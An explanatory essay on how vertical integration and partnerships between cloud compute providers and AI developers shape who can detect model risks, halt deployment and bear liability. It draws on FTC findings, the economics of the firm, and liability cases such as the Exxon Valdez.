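# Vertical Integration Between Compute Providers and AI Developers, and Who Answers for Safety

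## How AI developers obtain computing power, and four questions about responsibility

Vertical integration means that one company owns successive stages of production. In artificial intelligence, these stages are usually running the data centres and building the models that depend on them. Google does both. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, started by renting computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also bought stakes in them. How these companies divide the work affects who can notice that a model is dangerous, who can hold it back, and who pays for the damage if nobody stops it.

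### Training, serving and the road to the customer

Compute means the chips, data centres and electric power behind an AI model. A model developer, meaning a company that trains a model and decides on its release, needs compute for both training and inference. In training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the billions of numbers inside it until its predictions improve. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), which *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission, equates to roughly 112 million novels. Inference is computing an answer each time a user asks the trained model something, and its cost grows with the number of users.

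Developers want large amounts of compute because more of it has tended to produce better models. One cloud company wrote, in a document that FTC staff obtained, that the quality of results was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources" available. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and expected $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market tends towards a few very large producers because training costs the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. They considered serving cheap by comparison, but the combined cost of training and serving has become very large. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue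 of $11.6 billion, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. In the following quarter, $5 billion of short-term compute pushed the company into an operating loss, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips and pay manufacturers such as TSMC of Taiwan to make them. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design their own. The chips go into data centres, which need power, cooling and very fast connections between machines. A compute provider owns or operates these data centres and sells their use to model developers and other customers, usually over the internet as a "cloud" service.

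A model can then reach customers in two ways. The developer may sell it directly, through an app or an interface that lets other companies' software call the model. Or a compute provider may offer it in a catalogue alongside other developers' models, as Amazon does with Bedrock, Microsoft with its Azure catalogue and Google with Vertex AI. For example, the food-delivery company DoorDash built a voice assistant on Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. A person who talks to that assistant is dealing with at least three companies, but is probably aware of only one.

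Moving a model from one provider to another is slow. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not sell the AI chips they design, so a developer can use those chips only through their clouds, and software written for one type of chip often will not run on another. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's Azure cloud, and FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that the move was still under way 17 months later. The law firm BCLP's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026) points out that renegotiating a contract does not remove this kind of dependence, because no contract created it.

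### Three kinds of tie

A partnership is a long-term compute contract between separate companies, often with a minority shareholding that gives no control. Anthropic has one with Amazon, which supplies chips and data centres and owns a stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners".

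An exclusive cloud deal goes further and lets only one compute provider run or sell some or all of a developer's models. In February 2026, OpenAI made Amazon Web Services the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, its platform for building and managing AI agents (OpenAI, 2026). VentureBeat explained that this exclusivity is limited by design, since customers can also buy Frontier directly from OpenAI, in which case it runs on Microsoft's machines.

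Under common ownership, one company has both the compute and the model. Google designs chips, runs data centres and builds the Gemini models. The Gemini team came partly from DeepMind, a laboratory Google bought in 2014. Gemini is an in-house model line, meaning a family of models that a compute provider develops for itself.

Most of the large companies now have several of these ties at once. Amazon holds stakes in Anthropic, agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, sells both companies' models and develops its own, called Nova. Google supplies Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. In October 2026 Google also began offering OpenAI's models, which were then available on all three big American clouds, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). SpaceX trains its own models in data centres that it also rents to Anthropic,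 according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. Forlini noted that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own need for compute first. All three are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, competitors and customers.

Whether such close ties are good for safety was an open question well before they became this extensive. Vipra and Korinek thought that a producer with little competition might take more account of the risks of its models, because rivalry pushes companies to release quickly and spend less on safety research. They were writing about a market with fewer developers, though, and a merger between a developer and its compute provider does not change the number of developers. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) considered vertical integration and suggested that an integrated company might be better placed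 to meet strict security standards but might also be harder to regulate, since rules that require companies to report key inputs are harder to enforce when there is little public information about those inputs.

### What FTC staff found in the contracts

The most detailed public account of the partnerships comes from the FTC, the US competition and consumer-protection regulator. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to hand over their agreements and related internal documents, using a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. A year later its staff reported on three partnerships and their publicly reported investments: Microsoft–OpenAI ($13.75 billion), Amazon–Anthropic ($8 billion) and Google–Anthropic ($2.55 billion). The company documents ran only to September 2024, and staff removed names and figures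 to protect trade secrets, which is why many findings begin "at least one partnership". The companies have since changed some terms, including Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's models, which ended in 2026.

In all three partnerships, the compute provider stood to gain if the developer did well. Press reports described Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic as non-voting; staff knew of no public disclosure about the nature of Microsoft's holding. All three partnerships also reportedly had revenue-sharing terms, which could cover the developer's direct sales as well as sales through the provider's cloud. Some companies' documents treated an outright purchase of the developer as a possibility.

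A large part of each investment also returned to the investor as payment for compute, which staff called circular spending. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon over five years and at least $3 billion with Google, and OpenAI had promised to spend unspecified "billions" with Microsoft. One provider judged internally that it ran little risk, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner failed.

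Providers' rights to influence developers were more limited and varied more. At least one agreement let the provider's leaders consult with or advise the developer, and at least one entitled the provider to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and earlier, one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Several contracts restricted what the developer could do with other clouds. The most specific term staff described was a parity clause in at least one partnership, which barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud, and from keeping a substantially better version for its direct customers.

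Providers variously received their partners' model specifications, development methods, customer counts and weekly revenue trends. At least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Some engineers worked inside their employer's partner company, and one respondent called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Providers could also see how much customers used each model in their catalogues, including models from developers they had no partnership with.

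Hardly any of these terms concern safety. The only mention is a remark by an OpenAI spokesperson, made when Microsoft gave up its observer seat, that OpenAI would hold regular meetings with stakeholders to share progress and strengthen collaboration on "safety and security". Staff described no duty to pass on the results of safety tests, no duty to report incidents and no right for either side to suspend a model because it was found to be dangerous. This is only limited evidence that the agreements lack such terms, because the FTC was studying competition and none of the five sets of questions it sent to the companies mentions safety. The closest question was about influence over the launch and discontinuation of products. Safety terms may also exist in the passages that staff withheld.

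Some of the commercial terms still affect safety. A cautious developer might want to try a new model on its own service for a month, where it can monitor the model closely, before offering it to a cloud provider's business customers. The parity clause prohibits this, though the developer can still withhold the model everywhere. A licence can make even a full withdrawal less effective. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, compute and data to continue without it.

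### Four questions

Two terms help in comparing these arrangements. Deployment restraint is a decision to delay, limit or withdraw a model, or to forbid some uses of it. Safety accountability is the duty to explain such a decision and bear its consequences, before partners, courts, regulators or the public. A decision to release counts as a safety decision too, so a company can owe an account of a model that it chose not to restrain. Four questions, asked of each arrangement in turn, show where the two lie:

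1. Who can see the risk?
2. Who can stop deployment?
3. What does stopping cost that party?
4. Who answers for harm?

Identifying the risk requires knowing both what a model can do and how people are using it. The developer tests the model's capabilities, but the company that serves the model often holds the records of its use. The power to stop is also divided among companies. A developer can refuse to release a model, a provider can drop it from its catalogue or cut off the compute, and a business customer can switch off its own product.

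The cost of withdrawing a model depends heavily on the developer's compute contract. Under a take-or-pay commitment, the developer pays for a minimum amount of capacity whether or not it uses it, so it must keep paying after the model's income ends. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed to the same imbalance at Anthropic, whose customers can leave at any time. A person harmed by an AI product will normally begin by making a claim against the company that sold it. Whether the claim reaches companies further up the supply chain depends on the law, on what the companies have promised each other, and on whether the company at the end of the chain has any money.

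An invented case shows how the answers to the four questions can differ. Larch, a small developer, trains its model in the data centres of Northgate, a compute provider, and sells it only through Northgate's catalogue. Customers pay $300 million a month for the model, of which Northgate keeps $30 million and passes the rest to Larch. Larch owes Northgate $200 million a month for compute, whether or not Larch uses it. One customer, an online pharmacy called Pell, uses the model on its website to answer questions about medicines.

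Larch's testers discover that in very long conversations the model sometimes overstates a safe dose. They don't know that a pharmacy uses it, because Pell's contract is with Northgate. Northgate knows that Pell is a customer but doesn't know about the fault. The licence runs to the end of the year and has no clause on withdrawal for safety reasons, so Larch can only ask Northgate to take the model down, which Northgate could do in an afternoon. Withdrawing it for a month would cost Northgate its $30 million commission, but Northgate would still collect $200 million in rent. Larch would lose $270 million and still owe the rent, which gives it a strong reason to ask quietly or wait for a fix. Meanwhile a patient who has heard of Pell, but not of Larch or Northgate, takes the wrong dose and sues Pell.

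Suppose that Northgate had bought Larch the year before. It would hold the test results and the customer list as well as the switch, so it would be much better informed, and it would have enough money to pay a court's award. But using the switch would put all $300 million a month in sales at risk, less whatever the idle chips could earn on other work, rather than the $30 million it risked before. Its own exposure to the patient's claim would give it a reason to use the switch, but only to the extent that it expects a court to hold companies other than Pell liable.

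## What economic theory says ownership changes

When Northgate buys Larch, the test results, the customer list and the switch come under one owner. The two companies could have agreed to share all of these by contract, so the purchase matters for safety only if ownership does something that a contract cannot. Economists have studied what that might be since the 1930s, mostly using examples outside computing, such as printing presses, insurance agents and prisons.

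### The cost of dealing with outsiders

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. A worker who changes departments usually does so because a manager told him to, regardless of wages. Coase's answer was that using the market has costs, because people have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employment contract replaces many of these bargains with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within limits. Long supply contracts pose a related problem. The buyer can't know what it will want in three years, so the contract sets general terms and leaves the details for later. Coase thought this mattered more for services than for commodities, because buyers can describe a commodity's main features in advance.

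Compute is fairly close to a commodity because a contract can fix the number of chips, the hours and the price. Safety testing is much more like the services Coase described, since nobody knows in January which ability of a model due in June will need the most careful test. Coase's reasoning therefore suggests that a developer will buy compute by contract more readily than testing. It gives no reason for the company that directs the testing to own the data centre too.

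Coase also noticed that governments often treat a sale on the market differently from the same transfer inside a firm. A sales tax falls only on the sale. Safety rules can have the same gap. Suppose a law made compute providers report large sales of compute to outside developers. Northgate would have to report its large sales to Larch, but could stop reporting once it owned Larch, unless the law also covered internal use.

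Oliver Williamson, who developed Coase's idea from the 1970s onwards, argued that some dealings are expensive to handle by contract because of uncertainty about the future, how often the parties deal with each other, and investments that are worth much less with any other partner. All three factors are strongly present in safety testing. Larch's testers don't know what they will find, they start again with every release, and they build tools around the quirks of one model. These conditions favour doing the work inside the company that makes the model, where a manager can redirect the testers without reopening a contract.

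Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, used the example of a printing press to show how one party can exploit another's investment when that investment is tied to their deal. The owner installs the press for a publisher who promises $5,500 a day. Paying off the press costs $4,000 a day and running it costs $1,500, so the owner breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the original publisher can claim that business is bad and cut its payment to just over $3,500, and the owner is better off accepting than switching. The publisher gains almost $2,000 a day. If there were no second publisher, the owner could lose up to $3,000 a day before moving the press elsewhere became the better option.

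This is hold-up, which means using a partner's dependence to extract better terms after the partner has invested. The press owner can do it too, by inventing a breakdown the night before a newspaper has to appear. Klein and colleagues used hold-up to explain why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait and print anywhere, generally don't.

A developer whose software runs well on only one provider's chips is in the newspaper's position. A provider that has built a data centre for one developer is in the press owner's position, although it risks little if other customers want the chips. Hold-up can help or harm safety. Northgate could threaten to give Larch's chips to someone else unless Larch tests for another month, or unless Larch releases by March. Klein and colleagues point out that even an illegal threat can work, because the delay costs the victim money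 long before a court rules.

Companies defend themselves against hold-up by keeping standby facilities and by avoiding investments that tie them to one partner. AI developers get this protection by spreading their models over several clouds. But doing so also weakens any single provider's power to restrain a model on safety grounds, because the developer can run it on another cloud.

### Who decides when the contract doesn't

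Earlier theory made integration look like a solution to suppliers' self-interest. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked why a self-interested supplier would stop being self-interested after becoming an employee, and what limits the size of firms if buying suppliers always helps.

Their answer begins with the incomplete contract, one that does not settle what happens in every circumstance. Suppose a publisher orders copies from a printer and then finds that it could sell more. If the contract has no provision for another print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print one. Grossman and Hart call the right to make such decisions about an asset, where the contract leaves them open, a residual right of control. Owning an asset means having these rights over it. Larch's licence had no clause on withdrawal for safety reasons, and Northgate ran the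 machines, so Northgate could decide whether the model stayed up.

Grossman and Hart then built a model with two periods. At the start, the managers of two firms each make investments that no contract can describe, such as the effort of setting up a good team. Later, they face a decision about the assets that was too complicated to settle beforehand but is now clear. They bargain and choose what is best for the two of them together, whoever owns what. Ownership affects how they split the gain, because an owner can refuse to go along. A manager who expects a larger share invests more, and the other invests less. Buying the other firm therefore makes sense when one side's investment matters much more than the other's, while separate ownership does better when both matter.

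They found support in insurance. In property and casualty insurance, where renewals depend heavily on the agent's work, agents own the client list for about 65% of premiums. In life insurance, where customers seldom switch, the figure is about 12%.

For safety, the two investments might be Larch's work on finding faults and Northgate's work on watching how customers use the model. After a purchase, Northgate has more reason to invest in monitoring. Larch's researchers have less reason to invent better tests, because they can no longer hold back a model to bargain for a share of the benefit. Catching a fault like the wrong dose takes both kinds of work, so the argument favours keeping the companies separate, but only weakly, because the economic model assumes managers care only about their own gains, and many safety researchers work on faults for other reasons.

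Grossman and Hart also assumed that integration doesn't let an owner see anything new. An owner can audit a subsidiary, but a company can also agree to let a customer or supplier audit it. On this view, Northgate did not need to buy Larch to see its test results, since it could have written access to them into the compute contract. The assumption is hard to apply to companies that guard their research closely, and Grossman and Hart allowed for an exception. If a contract doesn't mention audits, the right to audit may come with ownership, in which case buying a developer changes who can see the risk.

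*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) reduces ownership to the power to exclude other people from an asset. A customer of an outside firm can only stop dealing with the whole firm, while an owner can dismiss one employee and keep the rest. Similarly, a compute provider with only a contract can cut off an AI developer, which also cuts off all of its models and customers. If the provider owned the developer, it could stop one project or replace the person who approved it. These smaller measures are easier to use, although a contract can supply some of them, for example by letting a provider drop a single model from its catalogue.

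Hart and Moore distinguish this control from a claim on profits, which a company can get by contract without owning anything. Amazon's and Google's reportedly non-voting stakes in Anthropic are claims on profits in this sense. Such a stake gives a provider a reason to care whether a scandal ruins the developer, but not the right to stop a release.

Hart and Moore's best-known example is a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and one rich customer. The chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that the customer values at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the customer. A three-way split gives the chef 80, which is less than the 100 spent, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef needs only the customer's agreement, gets 120 and learns the cuisine. For the same reason, Hart and Moore conclude that one person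 should own both of two things that are useless apart, such as a yacht's galley and its hull.

An outside laboratory that wanted to build special tests for Larch's model would be in the chef's position. It would need Larch for the model and Northgate for the machines, and each could ask for a share. Common ownership would remove one of those negotiations and make the investment more attractive. This argument is weaker if Larch's model can run on another company's machines, because the laboratory could then proceed without Northgate.

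### A test that no court can check

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, applied the theory to work whose quality is hard to specify in a contract, with private prisons as their main example. A contract can set the number of inmates and the price per day, but it can't fully cover how well the guards handle a fight. A manager can put effort into improving quality or into cutting costs, which usually lowers quality somewhat.

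Let *e* be the effort spent on cutting costs, *c(e)* the money it saves, and *b(e)* the monetary value of the quality it destroys. A unit of effort costs 1. In the conditions below, *c′(e)* and *b′(e)* are the additional saving and damage from a little more effort.

- The best level for everyone together satisfies *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*.
- A private contractor chooses *c′(e) = 1*.
- A public employee chooses *(λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1*.

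The contractor owns the prison and can cut costs without permission, so it ignores the damage to quality and cuts too much. The employee needs the government's approval and gets at most half of the net gain, so the employee cuts too little. That share is smaller the more easily the government can replace the employee. The contractor also works at least as hard on improving quality, because it keeps half the benefit and the employee gets no more than that. Private provision is always cheaper in this model, but its quality may be better or worse.

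A compute provider that sells another company's model is in a position similar to the government's. The economic model predicts that a separate developer will put more effort than an in-house team into both new safety methods and cutting corners. In-house provision has the clearest advantage when cost cuts do great damage and either new methods matter little or employees are hard to replace. Competition can reduce that advantage, because a contractor that cuts corners loses business if buyers can judge quality and go elsewhere. Buyers of AI models can judge fairly well whether a model writes good code, but they will rarely notice if it overstates a dose in one long conversation out of ten thousand. Other people harmed by a model may not be its customers.

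Hart and colleagues left out cost cuts that do more harm than they save, such as not training the guards, though they said their method could handle them. Skipping a safety test may well be such a cut. Suppose Larch can save $10 million by not testing its model in very long conversations. Skipping the test causes expected harm of $30 million, of which $12 million falls on Northgate, through lost customers and refunds, and $18 million on the public. Larch bears none of the harm, so it skips the test and gains $10 million.

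If Northgate owns Larch, the harm of 12 to Northgate and the saving of 10 from skipping the test are in the same accounts. Since 12 exceeds 10, the integrated company runs the test, but it gives no weight to the harm of 18 to the public. If only 6 of the harm fell on Northgate and 24 on the public, the integrated company would skip the test too, although the total harm would still be three times the saving. Common ownership changes the decision only when the test costs more than the harm to the developer alone but less than the harm to both companies together.

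The example assumes that the companies cannot write an enforceable contract about the test. If they could, Northgate would pay Larch 11 to run it, each would gain 1, and neither would need to buy the other. A clause requiring Larch to "test thoroughly" would not be enforceable, because a judge can't tell a thorough test from a token one. Even an enforceable contract would not account for the public's 18. Liability law can make the developer take some of it into account, unless the developer is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay for the harm it causes. Extended liability rules address that problem by making other companies pay as well.

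The example also assumes that everyone in the integrated company has the same goals. If Northgate pays Larch's managers a bonus for releasing on time, they may skip the test even if the company as a whole would be better off running it. Dismissing them is easier than proving a breach of contract, but Northgate first has to find out that they skipped the test.

Ownership can also make the decision worse, because the integrated company counts both partners' gains as well as their losses. Consider a case where the harm of 12 falls entirely on Larch, and Northgate earns 5 more if the model comes out early. On its own, Larch compares 12 with 10 and runs the test. The integrated company compares 12 with 15 and skips it. Which case is more common depends on whether compute providers stand to lose more from a bad release than they would gain from an early one.

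These effects of one partner's conduct on the other's business are called spillovers, and they may matter more in practice than hold-up. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002) based their account of alliances, *Relational Contracts in Strategic Alliances*, on detailed discussions with practitioners, who emphasised spillovers rather than investments tied to one partner.

### Promises that rest on future business

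Northgate and Larch might manage without a court or a purchase. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) studies informal agreements about things both partners can see but cannot prove to a judge. Such an agreement lasts only while the future relationship is worth more to each side than what it would gain by breaking its word today.

With the original numbers, suppose that Northgate's engineers can recognise a proper test. Northgate promises Larch 10, or slightly more, each time Larch runs one. Northgate avoids a loss of 12 and pays 10, so it gains 2 on every release. But once Larch has done the work, Northgate could refuse to pay. It would keep the 10 but lose the gain of 2 on each later release, because Larch would stop testing. If there is a one-in-six chance after each release that the relationship ends, Northgate can expect five more releases,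 worth 10 in all, which exactly equals what it would keep by refusing to pay. If the relationship is any less secure, Larch has good reason to doubt the promise and skip the test. Informal safety agreements should therefore be most reliable between partners who expect to stay together for a long time, and least reliable when one of them is about to change suppliers.

Baker and colleagues found that ownership changes the temptation to break informal agreements. A supplier that owns its product can sell it elsewhere if the buyer breaks a promise, while an employee can't because the employer owns the product. But an independent supplier also has a reason to spend effort making its product attractive to other buyers, which improves its bargaining position and may do nothing for the current buyer. Either arrangement can support the better informal agreement, depending on the circumstances.

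Economic theory gives reasons to doubt that the buyer of an AI laboratory could leave it alone and step in only when that does some good. Williamson thought such selective intervention impossible, since otherwise one enormous firm could own everything and lose nothing by it. In the model of Baker and colleagues, a firm that brings a supplier inside cannot reproduce the market's results, because its temptation to break its promises is too great. Grossman and Hart had earlier concluded that an owner can't bind itself to intervene selectively, because residual rights cover the matters that nobody specified in advance.

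Suppose Northgate buys Larch and promises that Larch's safety team will keep the final say on releases. Before the purchase, Northgate would have had to persuade or threaten Larch to get a model released. Afterwards, it can order the release. The safety team can resign, and the risk of losing good researchers may be enough to make Northgate keep its promise, but the team can no longer withhold the model because Northgate owns it. A written agreement that someone outside the company could enforce would be stronger, if it defined which decisions it covered.

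### Whether separate stages make refusal more likely

Everything so far concerns two companies, while AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* looks at the whole industry. It argues that slowing AI is easiest when companies have merged with their competitors but not with their suppliers. It imagines five companies without competitors: one makes the chips, one writes operating systems, one collects training data, one trains the basic models and one adapts them for particular uses. If any of the five becomes alarmed, it can make progress harder for the rest, who have nobody else to turn to. If one company ran all five stages, slowing AI would depend on that company's caution alone. AI Impacts adds that antitrust law usually favors the opposite arrangement, treating mergers between competitors as the problem and mergers with suppliers as acceptable.

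The effect of integration depends heavily on the absence of competitors. If each company is willing to restrain AI with probability 0.2, independently of the others, an integrated monopoly acts with probability 0.20. With five separate stages and one company at each, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67.

If there are three rivals at each of the five stages, a refusal has an effect only if all three rivals at a stage refuse, since customers can otherwise buy from one that is still selling. The chance of that is 0.2³, or 0.008, at any one stage, and about 0.04 for at least one of the five. If three integrated companies compete instead, the chance that all three refuse is 0.008.

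As AI Impacts argues, separate stages are more likely to produce restraint than integrated companies, with or without rivals. But adding two substitutes at every stage cuts the chance of restraint from 0.67 to 0.04, a much larger drop than integration causes. The industry has substitutes at several stages. If one of the big American clouds dropped OpenAI's models, for example, two others would still sell them. A single integrated competitor also weakens the argument considerably. If a company that owned all five stages competed with the five separate monopolies, the chance that both routes were restrained would be about 0.13.

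The assumption of independence is doubtful because AI companies read the same research, hear from the same officials and often share investors. Suppose instead that alarming evidence appears with probability 0.25, and that each company is willing to act with probability 0.8 if it appears and never otherwise. Each company's overall chance of being willing to act is still 0.2.

| Structure of the industry | Companies decide independently | Companies respond to shared evidence |
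|---|---|---|
| One integrated monopoly | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Five stages, one company at each | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Five stages, three rivals at each | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Three integrated rivals | 0.008 | 0.13 |

When companies see the same evidence of danger, separating the stages adds little to the chance of restraint if there is only one company at each stage, but nearly doubles it if there are rivals. Shared evidence makes the most difference in the competitive cases, where restraint becomes far more likely than when companies judge the danger independently. On these numbers, good public evidence of danger would do more for restraint in a competitive industry than breaking up integrated companies.

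Correlation can also work against restraint, because a company that expects its rivals to carry on may see no point in stopping. The presence of substitutes could therefore push its willingness below 0.2. Willingness also varies by stage, since a chip maker may never hear of a worrying test result. If only the two companies that train and adapt models can see the danger, the figure of 0.67 falls to 0.36. A supplier may also have signed away its freedom to refuse. Residual rights cover only what the contract leaves open, so a cloud company that has promised capacity for five years has to break its contract to withhold it.

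Cost is an argument for keeping the companies separate. Withdrawing Larch's model would cost Northgate far more if it owned Larch than if it only distributed the model, so a separate distributor may be more willing to refuse to distribute it than an integrated company with the same views about danger.

AI Impacts says that no single stage could stop AI completely, since there are several ways to make progress, so 0.67 is at best the chance that somebody slows it down. A single owner can also create risks unrelated to its willingness to act. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) cites the 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud, which compromised US institutions and may have endangered all of Microsoft's other customers.

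### Joining the model to the application

These probabilities take each company's willingness as given. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead derives companies' choices from their profits. The integrated company in the paper combines a model developer with a deployer, a business that adapts a model into a product for users.

In their model, a developer sets a licence fee for its AI model and decides how much technical information to publish. The deployer adapts the AI model and gains experience that makes it cheaper to adapt again. In a second period, a rival AI model appears and the deployer can switch. Integration removes the fee between the two companies, which encourages more work on the product. It also commits the deployer to the developer's AI model, even if the rival would be cheaper to adapt.

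The result depends on how much the deployer learns from experience with one model. Xu and colleagues measure application quality by the effort spent on adaptation. With no learning and the values behind several of their charts, their formulas give a separate deployer a quality of about 3.1 in the first period and 14.1 in the second, after it switches to the rival. The integrated company reaches 6.25 in both periods, and its users are much worse off. With fairly strong learning, the integrated company reaches about 13.3 in the second period, and its users do slightly better over the two periods together. Integration raises the companies' joint profit, users' benefit and total welfare when learning is above certain levels, and lowers all three when it is below them.

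Committing to one model could affect safety as well as price. A separate deployer that discovers a fault can switch to a rival's model, but the integrated company cannot in the main version of Xu and colleagues' analysis. They also examine a looser arrangement in which the company may use the rival's model for some of its work, and find that this raises welfare compared with a full commitment to one model.

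Their measure of welfare adds the profits of the two developers and the deployer to the benefit to users. It leaves out harm to outsiders, so greater use of a model always counts as a gain. The analysis also has no compute provider, so its findings cannot show whether a company like Northgate should own one like Larch. They do show that common ownership can leave customers better or worse off even when no one is harmed. Adding harm to the analysis would require knowing how much of it the companies expect to pay for.

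## Oil shipping after the Exxon Valdez and the use of outside firms to limit liability

The damages a company expects to pay can also determine whether it does dangerous work itself. A large company may hand the work to a small firm that could never pay for a disaster, or bring it in-house to control how carefully people do it. Economists have found evidence of both responses, and the clearest case of bringing work in-house comes from American oil tankers in 1990.

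### Companies that cannot pay

A company with assets of $30,000 has the same reason to avoid an accident that costs other people $100,000 as one that costs them $30,000, because it loses everything either way. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, based the standard analysis on this observation. He called a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay some part of what it owes, so a rich company can also be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. One of his examples is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility is too willing to build the plant and may then spend too little on running it safely.

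The legal rule affects how much a company with limited assets underspends on safety. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of harm and a $5 million test cuts its probability from 2% to 1%. The test prevents $10 million of expected harm, so it is worth running. A company with $400 million in assets would skip it under strict liability, because the test reduces its own expected loss by only $4 million. Under negligence, it would run the test, because doing so removes its liability and saves it $8 million in expected losses. A company with less than $250 million in assets would skip the test under either rule.

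Similarly, Shavell's general result is that a negligence rule leads some companies to take proper care even though they could not pay for the harm. The rule works only if a court can recognise proper care, and the difficulty of judging this made Larch's promise to "test thoroughly" unenforceable.

Insurance doesn't solve the problem by itself. The company with $30,000 has little reason to buy $100,000 of cover, because seven-tenths of its premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. A government can make insurance compulsory, which improves care if insurers can observe a company's precautions and charge accordingly. If they can't, the company may be less careful than when its own assets were at risk. A government can also require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005) warned in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may keep out some parties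 that ought to be allowed in.

Shavell argued in 1986 that extending liability to a third party, such as a parent company, would reduce risk to the extent that this party has its own assets at stake and can control what the injurer does.

### Handing the hazard to a small firm

In 1973, Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm owned and run by two former Allied employees. Allied sold the firm raw materials and bought back the Kepone. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes how both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River, and how fumes from the small firm's plant occasionally stopped traffic nearby. In 1975 the US Environmental Protection Agency decided that the plant had to be torn down and the site cleaned up. It also fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the firm was worth $32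 at the time and never paid.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behaviour across the US economy. They studied hazards that cause disease long after exposure, such as workplace carcinogens. Damages can be enormous, and the delay gives a company many ways to put its assets out of reach before anyone sues. Using data on small firms entering the economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability rules changed, they estimated that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20%.

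That is a large effect to infer from counts of new firms, which don't show whether larger firms passed risky work to them. Alberini and Austin had more direct evidence on harm, comparing toxic spills between 1987 and 1995 in states that made polluters strictly liable and states that required proof of negligence. In the published version (2002), they found that strict liability reduced both the number and the severity of spills. But smaller firms were associated with more spills in the strict-liability states, which suggests that they had specialised in riskier processes. The number of small firms had not necessarily grown, so the risky work may have moved to small firms that already existed.

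### What the oil companies did

In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Exxon paid more than $300 million in private settlements and agreed to spend about $2 billion on restoring the environment. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which increased the liability of tanker owners and operators and let the states set their own rules. All 23 coastal states did so, and 20 set no limit on a company's liability.

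Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that the big oil companies relied more on their own tankers after the Act, though they had been relying on them less since the 1970s. Shipping associations had warned that responsible companies would abandon American waters to small operators with old ships and few assets, and President Bush expressed a similar worry when he signed the Act.

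Brooks explains why with a numerical example. An oil company can ship a cargo itself or hire a carrier with assets of 500. The shipment earns 100 if it arrives and nothing if it spills, and a spill does 1,000 of damage. Careful shipping costs 10 and leaves a 1% chance of a spill, while careless shipping costs 2 and leaves a 2% chance. The oil company can pay for the full damage, so it expects to earn 79 from careful shipping and 76 from careless shipping, and it chooses to be careful. The carrier can pay for only about half the damage, so if it ships the cargo, the two companies together expect to earn 84 from careful shipping and 86 from careless shipping. They therefore do best with a careless carrier, and people living on the coast bear the damage it can't pay for.

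If the oil company has a probability *q* of having to pay whatever the carrier can't, the two companies' expected profit with a careless carrier falls to 86 − 10*q*, so hiring the carrier beats careful in-house shipping only if *q* is below 0.7. If the damage from a spill doubles to 2,000, expected profit is 86 − 30*q* with the careless carrier and 69 with careful in-house shipping, and the threshold drops to about 0.57. At *q* = 0.6, the doubling makes the oil company ship its own oil.

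By the same arithmetic, the shipping associations would have been right if *q* were zero, because doubling the damage would widen the careless carrier's advantage from 7 to 17. On these numbers, higher damages make hiring less attractive only if the oil company has a better than even chance of having to pay for its carrier's spill.

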